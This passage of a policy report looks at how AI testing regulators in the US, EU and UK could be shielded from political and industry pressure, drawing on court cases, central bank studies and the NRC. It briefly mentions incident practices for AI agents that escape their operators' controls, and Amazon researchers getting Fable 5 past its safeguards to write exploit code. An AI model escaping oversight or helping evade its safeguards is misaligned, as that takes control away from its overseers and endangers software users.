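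The majority also held that a valid cause must be serious enough to suggest that a governor is unfit for the job, and can't be an excuse for finding a "more congenial" replacement. But the justices did not fully define cause, so Trump could try again with a proper hearing, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* explains.

The majority then declared the Fed's protection constitutional. Roberts compared the Fed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which operated outside the president's control. He described how the revolutionary Congress had printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and then realised that it had to limit its own power. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the First Bank because he thought that even a suspicion of political interference would damage its credit. Almost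 two centuries later, economists named this the problem of credible commitment.

The same reasoning could apply to AI safety tests, since people would trust a certificate less if they suspected that the White House had ordered it. Sotomayor asked why the principle should protect only monetary policy, but the majority relied on the Fed's particular history. The Congressional Research Service suggests in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) that courts may look for a founding-era equivalent before they protect any other agency.

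The nearest equivalent to an AI testing body may be the Mint Board of 1792, a group of senior officials who checked the metal content of U.S. coins. Sotomayor cited the board as an early body with some independence. Roberts replied that the president could dismiss most of its members, who were cabinet secretaries, and could also have removed the Chief Justice from the board.

DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reads *Cook* differently, as putting the Fed among bodies that do not exercise executive power. If that were the test, Congress might design an AI body to pass it. But Sotomayor pointed out that the Fed can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power. The Fed's exception is better explained by history than by its functions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*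 and dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

Congress could try giving AI testing to the Fed, but that would risk the independence of monetary policy. Sotomayor asked what would happen to the Fed's protection if Congress added functions that the early banks never had, and the majority did not answer.

### Protections that do not depend on dismissal

The Congressional Research Service's companion paper, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), describes what Congress can still do, such as requiring Senate approval for appointments and regulating how an agency makes decisions. None of these measures stops a president from dismissing an agency's head, but some would make the dismissal less useful to him.

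Congress has fairly firm legal grounds for funding a regulator without an annual vote. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But the bureau's director has to request the money, and in February 2025 the acting director, whom Trump had appointed, told the Fed that the bureau would take nothing for the next quarter. Congress could make payments to an AI regulator automatic, but a hostile director could still leave the money unspent.

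Congress might be able to protect the people who run the tests from dismissal. Since 1886 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of some lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints, and *Slaughter* did not overrule those decisions. A chief scientist might therefore keep the legal protection from dismissal that the agency's head has lost.

But Roberts's argument depends on a chain of command that runs from the president to the "lowest officers", and the government's lawyer did not deny that it applies to some of them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad". She thinks it could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists civil-service protection among the questions the Court left open. The president can already move employees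 into categories with less protection.

A duty to give reasons is legally safer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on agency procedure. Such a duty can also constrain an agency. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was a pretext. Most of the current bills would have the same department decide on AI releases.

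An official with good advisers can still write a plausible justification for a decision the White House has already made, especially when experts' estimates of a risk differ tenfold. The White House can also change a rule before the public sees any reasons for it. Gorsuch noted that its regulatory office has long reviewed major rules from ordinary agencies, and that a 2025 executive order extended the review to many formerly independent ones.

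The president cannot dismiss the judges who review a regulator's decisions, but those judges can do little about a lenient regulator. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they should not interfere with an agency's decision not to act. Someone who merely fears a catastrophe would also struggle to show the concrete personal injury that a federal lawsuit requires. Congress could help by requiring the agency to act whenever a model fails a specified test. A competitor that had lost sales to that model might then be able to sue the agency for failing to act.

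Judges may also take powers away from the agency. Gorsuch urged the Court to limit vague grants of power more strictly, now that the president controls how agencies use them. The Court already requires clear authority from Congress when an agency claims an extraordinary power. A law with a numerical cap on risk would be easier to defend than the broad rule-making power that the June House draft would give the Commerce Secretary. Legislators therefore have both a legal and a democratic reason to set the cap themselves.

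A less familiar option is to set voting rules, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority. Suppose an AI law barred any model that failed its tests unless four members of a five-seat commission voted for a waiver. A president with three allies on the commission could dismiss the other two members, but he would still be one vote short until the Senate confirmed a new member willing to vote for the waiver.

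The drawback, as the Congressional Research Service warns, is that an agency may become unable to act quickly or at all. If the law lets developers release models until the commission objects, a commission without a quorum cannot block any release. The voting rule would protect the public only if the law kept a failed model off the market by default.

The president can't dismiss state officials, and states can protect their own regulators from dismissal if their constitutions allow it. But Congress can override state AI law, as several of the proposals before it would. State agencies also lack routine access to classified intelligence about weapons, and a governor can pressure a state regulator much as a president can pressure a federal one.

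### When private rules become binding

A private board is the other way to put decision-makers beyond the president's control, and Thomas uses one for his self-regulatory organisation. But under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot let private people make binding rules for others unless a government body has the final say.

The doctrine goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that the law gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might be opposed to theirs. Congress then passed a new law that let boards of producers only propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*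 (1940).

In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing under the FTC's supervision. A federal appeals court ruled against this arrangement in 2022, because the FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the law and had no power to rewrite it. Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. Appeals courts then disagreed over whether the authority could investigate and punish violations itself.

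FINRA has run into the same problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts treated AI the same way, a private body might find that a model had failed its biological-weapons test but be unable to ban it until the supervisor had reviewed the case. To address this, Thomas would let the supervisor enforce the rules directly. He would also have Congress limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit the rules, so that a politicised supervisor could not rewrite the whole rulebook.

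Too much government control creates a different problem. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Court treated Amtrak, the passenger rail company, as part of the government for constitutional purposes. It did so because Congress had created Amtrak to serve public goals and the government had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. If the supervisor had the same power to appoint most of an AI board, the president could probably claim the right to dismiss its members too.

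A workable design therefore has to give the government control over the rules but not over who sits on the regulator. Licensed verifiers raise fewer legal problems, as long as they only report whether a model meets the government's criteria and an official decides how to respond.

### How much discretion the EU can delegate

American courts now ask whether the president controls the people who carry out the law. EU courts are more concerned with whether the institutions created by the treaties have given away decisions that are theirs to make.

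The main precedent is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could not exempt these bodies from duties it had itself, such as giving reasons for decisions. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers and had to be able to check how the bodies used them. It could not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's policy choices would then replace its own.

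A strict reading of *Meroni* would rule out an EU agency that made important decisions about AI. The Court relaxed the doctrine in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12, 2014), a case about short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban the practice in an emergency, and Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion.

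The Court disagreed. The agency could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability had effects across borders and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other authorities, consider factors listed in the law, and review any ban at least every three months. These conditions still left room for expert judgement, but the Court accepted this because the law defined the power precisely and judges could review its use.

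An AI agency with similar limits would probably be lawful, for example one that could suspend a model for three months if the model failed a specified test and no national authority had acted. A power to decide how many expected deaths were acceptable in return for better medicines would be much harder to defend legally. EU law therefore allows something close to operational independence but makes goal independence very hard to delegate.

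Banking offers a way to handle decisions that fall in between. The Single Resolution Board draws up plans for winding up failing banks, but the European Commission must endorse or object to the discretionary parts within 24 hours. An AI agency could propose to block a model on the same terms. The Commission would keep the final decision, but it would have to decide quickly and take responsibility for the outcome.

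### The AI Office and its national counterparts

None of these limits applies to the AI Office, because it is not a separate legal body. The AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats references to the office as references to the Commission. The EU treaties partly protect the office from national governments by forbidding commissioners to take instructions from them. But the office has no protection from the commissioners themselves, who can weigh an enforcement decision against trade negotiations or industrial policy. Companies can challenge its fines before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase them.

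For data protection, by contrast, the EU treaties require independent authorities to enforce people's rights over their personal data, and legislation requires those authorities to act with "complete independence". In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court found that German states had broken this rule by keeping the authorities that oversaw private companies under government supervision. The risk of political influence was enough, even without proof that a minister had interfered, because an authority might decide cases with its supervisor's wishes in mind.

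Germany objected that democracy required somebody to supervise the authorities. The Court answered that parliaments could still appoint the authorities' leaders, define their powers and demand reports, and that courts could review their decisions.

The Court also protects these officials from losing their posts early through a reorganisation. In 2012, Hungary replaced its data-protection commissioner's office with a new authority, which cut short the commissioner's six-year term. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014) the Court ruled that this broke EU law, since a regulator who fears losing office this way may start to obey the government.

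The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments must give them enough money and expert staff. But the act doesn't require complete independence or set rules on dismissal, so a government could probably give the job to an office inside a ministry. For high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as policing, border control and the courts, however, governments must use their data-protection authority or another body that meets the same standard of independence.

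The amendments of July 2026 appear to have kept these requirements. They also widened the AI Office's role, mainly by giving it more responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Some work has therefore moved from national authorities, which must be independent, to an office inside the Commission.

The act's scientific panel has more independence but very little power. Its members must have no ties to AI providers, publish their interests and take instructions from nobody. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to. The Commission also selects the panel's members, so it might replace them at the next round of appointments if they send too many unwelcome alerts.

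The EU could give a future AI agency stronger protection by ordinary legislation, within the limits of *Meroni*. Making it as secure as the European Central Bank would require a treaty change ratified by every member state.

### What a British statute can do

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so a British AI regulator would face neither the removal problem in *Slaughter* nor the limits on delegation in *Meroni*. Parliament could give its leaders fixed terms, limit the grounds for dismissal, guarantee its funding and stop ministers from interfering in individual cases. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, ministers can give the Health and Safety Executive general directions, but they can't tell it how to enforce the law in a particular case.

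Parliament cannot bind its successors, however. It gave the Financial Services Authority broad powers in 2000 and passed an act to break it up in 2012, after the banking crisis. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the government could remove the Information Commissioner only if both houses of Parliament asked for it. A 2025 act then provided for abolishing the office and moved its work to a new commission. A government with a secure majority could do the same to an AI regulator it disliked, though it would have to defend the change in public.

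UK AISI has even less protection. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute establishes it or defines its work. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They didn't need a vote in Parliament to do this, and they could close the institute without one too. It also has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, so its access depends on agreements that companies can decline to renew.

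In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. The government does not have to accept the recommendation. If it did, the bill could turn UK AISI into the regulator or keep it as a separate testing body. In either case Parliament would have to decide whether ministers could overrule the institute's findings, which is currently entirely up to ministers.

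## Whether protection from politicians improves decisions

Where the law allows a legislature to protect a regulator, the protection is worth having only if it improves decisions. Most of the evidence comes from central banks, because dozens of countries have made theirs independent and statisticians measure inflation every month. Nuclear safety is one long and disputed case. The AI testing bodies in Washington and London have no such protection, and politicians have already changed what both do.

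### The Bank of England since 1997

Before May 1997, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who runs the Treasury, set British interest rates on the Bank of England's advice. The new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave up this power five days after his party won the general election. A committee of nine now votes on the rate. Five are Bank officials and four are outside experts whom the Chancellor appoints. A Treasury official attends but can't vote, and the Bank publishes how each member voted. The Chancellor still sets the inflation target every year.

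Investors seem to have believed in the Bank of England's independence after 1997. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson, in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (2010), compared interest rates on ordinary government bonds and inflation-protected ones. The gap between the two roughly measures how much inflation investors expect many years ahead. Before 1997 the British gap moved in response to surprising economic news, and afterwards it hardly did. But the American gap kept moving with the news, although the Federal Reserve was independent throughout. The Fed had no public inflation target until 2012, so Britain's clear target may have mattered as much as the Bank's independence from ministers.

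Britain had also adopted an inflation target in 1992, and inflation was already close to 2.5% when Brown acted. Independence didn't stop inflation from reaching 11.1% in October 2022, after energy prices rose sharply.

### Comparing central banks across countries

One country can't settle the matter, so economists score the independence of many central banks and compare the scores with inflation. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti did this for 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored 16 features of each country's law from 0 to 1 and combined them as

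$$I = 0.20\,G + 0.15\,P + 0.15\,O + 0.50\,L,$$

where $G$ covers the governor's appointment, term and dismissal, $P$ covers who makes policy, $O$ covers the bank's objectives, and $L$ covers limits on lending to the government. A bank with strict lending limits and no other protection would score 0.5, while one with a perfectly protected governor and nothing else would score 0.2. The index therefore gives most weight to a protection that has no counterpart in AI regulation.

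The best-known result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which covered 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and used central bank independence scores from 1 (least independent) to 4 (most independent). Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and averaged about 3% inflation. New Zealand, Spain and Italy scored below 2 and averaged between 7% and 9%. Countries with independent central banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

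Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found a similar pattern in rich countries, but in developing countries the legal score was almost unrelated to inflation. The turnover of central bank governors was a much better indicator. Argentina, for example, replaced its governor almost once a year and had very high inflation. Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, since a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. A government may also dismiss a governor because inflation is already high.

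None of this proves that central bank independence lowers inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a financial industry hurt by inflation will lobby for both an independent central bank and low inflation, so the two would appear together even if the law granting independence had no effect. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as how much they trade.

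More recent work is more favourable to independence. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010). They found that journals had favoured striking results, but independence still had a real effect on inflation after they corrected for this. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation there too, and the relationship was stronger in more democratic countries.

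A law protecting a regulator from politicians works only if the government obeys it. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues, found that central-bank reforms reduced inflation most in countries with moderate restraints on their rulers. Governments could ignore the new law where courts and legislatures were weak, and policy was already fairly good where those institutions were strong.

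Politicians can press a regulator in private even when they obey the law that protects its independence. President Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used records of presidents' meetings and calls with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016 to estimate the effects of such pressure, and found that it raised prices for years without raising output.

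Open dismissals can be more damaging. Turkey's president removed three central-bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation was about 16% when the last of them left and above 85% in October 2022. World energy prices contributed, but few other countries had inflation nearly this high.

### From inflation to catastrophes

Parts of the Bank of England's arrangement would suit an AI regulator, including its division of labour with ministers and its published votes. Politicians face a similar temptation in both cases, because they gain quickly from leniency and the damage comes later.

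But a central bank gets a new inflation figure every month, while nobody observes a catastrophe that a regulator has prevented. Suppose a good AI regulator would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The country would still get through ten years without a catastrophe 82% of the time under the bad regulator, compared with 90% under the good one. For a run of quiet years to be 20 times likelier under the good regulator, it would have to last $n$ years, where

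$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^n = 20,$$

which gives about 295 years.

Voters can see what they lose when a regulator blocks a model but not the attack the model might have caused, so they are likely to push politicians towards leniency. This is one reason to insulate the regulator from politicians. But insulation is also riskier when prevented attacks can't be seen. A central bank that keeps interest rates too high will soon see unemployment rise, whereas an AI regulator could block harmless models for years and sincerely believe it was preventing disasters.

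A central bank can also correct many mistakes by changing the interest rate at its next meeting, but an AI regulator can't correct its mistake once a developer has published a dangerous model's files. An AI regulator has to get access to the models it judges, whereas a central bank can find out the inflation rate without commercial banks' permission.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Nuclear regulators also have to prevent accidents that almost never happen. The US Atomic Energy Commission originally both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that a severe accident could kill up to 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s, researchers raised that estimate to as many as 45,000, and the commission withheld their update until 1973.

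Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the job of promoting nuclear power to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. It also insulated the NRC from politicians by giving its five commissioners staggered five-year terms, allowing no more than three to belong to one party, and limiting the president's grounds for dismissing them.

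Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the old attitude of promoting nuclear power persisted at the NRC. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chair more power.

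Separating a regulator from the people who promote an industry and protecting it from the president are different reforms. Congress could move AI testing from the Commerce Department to a new body and still let the president dismiss that body's head.

The main complaint today is that protection from politicians made the NRC too cautious. President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) accuses it of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. The order points out that only two of the reactors authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. A company that waits years for a licence also pays the NRC by the hour for its review.

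The small number of new reactors isn't good evidence against the NRC by itself. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing became expensive, and utilities had begun cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) reports that more than half of the rise in construction costs from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy safety rules, so the NRC may still have contributed to the rise.

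The NRC has also been too lenient at times. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year for inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay. Protecting commissioners from removal by the president didn't prevent this, because the pressure didn't come from the president.

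Trump's order sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its radiation standards. In June 2025, three weeks after signing it, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without citing any of the legal grounds for removal. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned soon afterwards. In September, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the administration could fire him any day.

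Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 originally scheduled. But Congress had already passed a law in July 2024 requiring the NRC to work more efficiently, so the dismissal may have contributed little. The faster review also doesn't show whether the staff examined the design less carefully. That will be hard to judge until the reactor has run for years, and it may still be hard then.

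The administration has also partly reversed the 1974 separation. Another May 2025 order created a programme in which the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, approves test reactors that don't need an NRC licence. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety requirements and shared the new versions with companies before the public could see them. Outsiders therefore could not check beforehand whether the department had removed only needless paperwork.

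### How politicians changed CAISI

CAISI has never had even the NRC's formal protection. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No statute defined its work, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rename it and change its purpose by announcement in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to MeriTalk, Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had been voluntary.

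Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the new mandate focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mandate also covered foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and required the center to resist burdensome regulation abroad. But much of the testing continued. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* notes that the center's national-security testing group, which includes experts from the defence and energy departments, kept expanding under its new leadership.

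Political control tightened in 2026. In April, the White House removed the center's director, Collin Burns, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented Executive Order 14409. The center continued testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

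By August, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

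Politicians changed the center's priorities, replaced its leader and stopped it from publishing, but no report has shown that anyone altered a test result. Security officials may have had a good reason to keep some findings secret, since a detailed assessment could help an attacker. But halting all publication removes the easiest way for outsiders to notice if somebody starts altering results.

The center still does some public work. It helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a mandate to make developers report AI incidents, as Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*.

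### UK AISI under a different government

Britain's AI institute has no more legal protection than CAISI. It grew out of a government taskforce created in 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025, ministers renamed it, narrowed its remit and added a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute continued to test models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities.

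This was also a change of mandate, but the institute has kept publishing and gained influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. Developers choose what to include, so the count is only a rough guide to the quality of either body's work.

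Money explains some of the difference. UK AISI has several times CAISI's funding and, by Transformer's count, more than three times its staff. CAISI's budget of about $15 million this year includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. British ministers, unlike the White House, have wanted a prominent testing body and paid for one. So a testing body can do good technical work without protection from politicians while they support it, but protection is supposed to help when they withdraw that support.

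### The restriction on Fable 5

Politicians can be too strict as well as too lenient, though most arguments for insulating regulators from them assume leniency. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only selected partners received Mythos. Three days later, the Commerce Department, under an administration that opposes AI regulation, sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use either model (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

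Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that treating such a narrow weakness as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

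The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's response. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* relays this defence and adds that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and that the government disclosed no specific threat.

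CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and business leaders, and CAISI's results had little influence on it. Anthropic says CAISI researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own account, so this claim rests on the word of Anthropic, which wanted the restriction lifted.

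The department allowed some American organizations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Lutnick wrote on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). He set out the company's promises in another private letter, which gave other developers no clear standard to follow.

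If Amazon found only what Anthropic describes, the government probably overreacted by cutting off a widely used model over something that weaker models could do. If officials knew of a more serious danger, they acted faster than a commission might have. The public evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, so outsiders can't be sure which is true.

Protecting officials from dismissal would not necessarily have helped, because a commissioner whom nobody could dismiss might also have sent an unexplained letter on a Friday afternoon. Requiring the department to publish the legal standard and its reasons for a shutdown, with secret details removed, would have addressed the problem more directly. Even in an emergency, the department could have acted at once and published its reasons a few days later.

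### Electricity and telephone regulators

Studies of utilities cover many more regulators than studies of nuclear safety do. Once a company has built a power station, a government can win votes by forcing down the price of its electricity, so companies that expect this are reluctant to build.

In *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity in Developing Economies* (2006), John Cubbin and Jon Stern scored 28 countries from 1980 to 2001 on whether they had a regulatory law, a regulator outside the ministry, funding from licence fees, and freedom from civil-service pay scales. Countries with more of these features had more generating capacity per person, and the benefit grew as the regulators gained experience.

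The evidence from telephone regulation is similar but less uniform. Scott Wallsten's *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Africa and Latin America* (2001) covers 30 countries from 1984 to 1997. Privatizing the telephone company brought few benefits by itself, but countries that also had a separate regulator did better on network capacity. Competition had the most consistent benefits.

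In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied the fees that new telephone companies in 15 EU countries paid to connect to the former monopoly's network. Governments still owned large stakes in many of the former monopolies, which gave them a reason to favour those companies. Fees tended to be higher where the government's stake was larger, but this relationship was weaker where the regulator was more independent. A government that counts on AI companies for economic growth and military strength has a comparable reason to favour them, even if it owns no shares.

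Researchers disagree about how far a statute makes a regulator independent in practice. In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared European agencies and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used appointments of agency heads as a sign of political control. They found that formal protection made a substantial difference, and that respect for the law and the number of political actors who could block a change also mattered.

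In all of these studies, the effect of protecting a regulator is hard to separate from the effect of being the kind of country that protects one. A government that respects contracts may set up an independent regulator, but it might have treated investors fairly without one. Researchers can compare a country before and after it makes its regulator independent, but governments often privatize companies, admit competitors and rewrite their laws at about the same time.

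The studies also tend to measure several protections together. Cubbin and Stern's score doesn't isolate the effect of fee funding in a country where the president can dismiss the regulator at will, which is the combination Congress would most likely have to use for AI after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The utility studies measure prices and investment, which are weak evidence of whether a regulator can recognize a dangerous model or would block too many safe ones.

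Better evidence for AI would have to come from actual decisions. Two testing bodies could examine the same models separately and file their results with an outside party before any politician saw them. If one government later published a result that differed from the filed one, the change would be visible. CAISI and UK AISI have already agreed to share research and testing, so they could start with the next model they both receive.

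## What limits industry influence over a regulator

Companies can influence a regulator through its funding, its staff's career prospects, the information it relies on, access to its officials, and a shared way of thinking about risk. For example, comparing CAISI's results with UK AISI's would reveal much less if both had relied on the developer's own tests, or if testers at both hoped to work for the developer later. Safeguards exist for each kind of influence, but researchers have tested few of them well.

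### Who chooses, pays and checks the examiner

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered polluting factories to undergo outside audits. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the fee barely covered the cost of measuring pollution properly, and the state's pollution board had too few staff to inspect every factory itself.

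Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them in a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
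- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate readings.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The team also sent engineers to some of these plants to find out how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the legal limit, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

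Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all the changes together. The rechecks probably matter a great deal. If engineers recheck a random 20% of reports, and an auditor falsifies five reports, the chance that at least one of the five gets rechecked is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$.

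Examiners may favour whoever hires them even when they have no future business to protect. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous.

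Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval. But 3ie found that Gujarat had still not introduced the on-site rechecks by 2019. Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests that the cause may be a lack of resources or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but continued to let factories certify themselves.

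The common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI would also take the choice of verifier away from the developer and pay for repeat tests. A repeat test would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the same number of attempts, or the two results could differ even if neither verifier had done anything wrong. The developer would therefore have to keep a copy of every version that a verifier had tested. Random assignment would also be harder with AI, because only a handful of organisations may be able to run a given test.

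### What drug companies' fees bought

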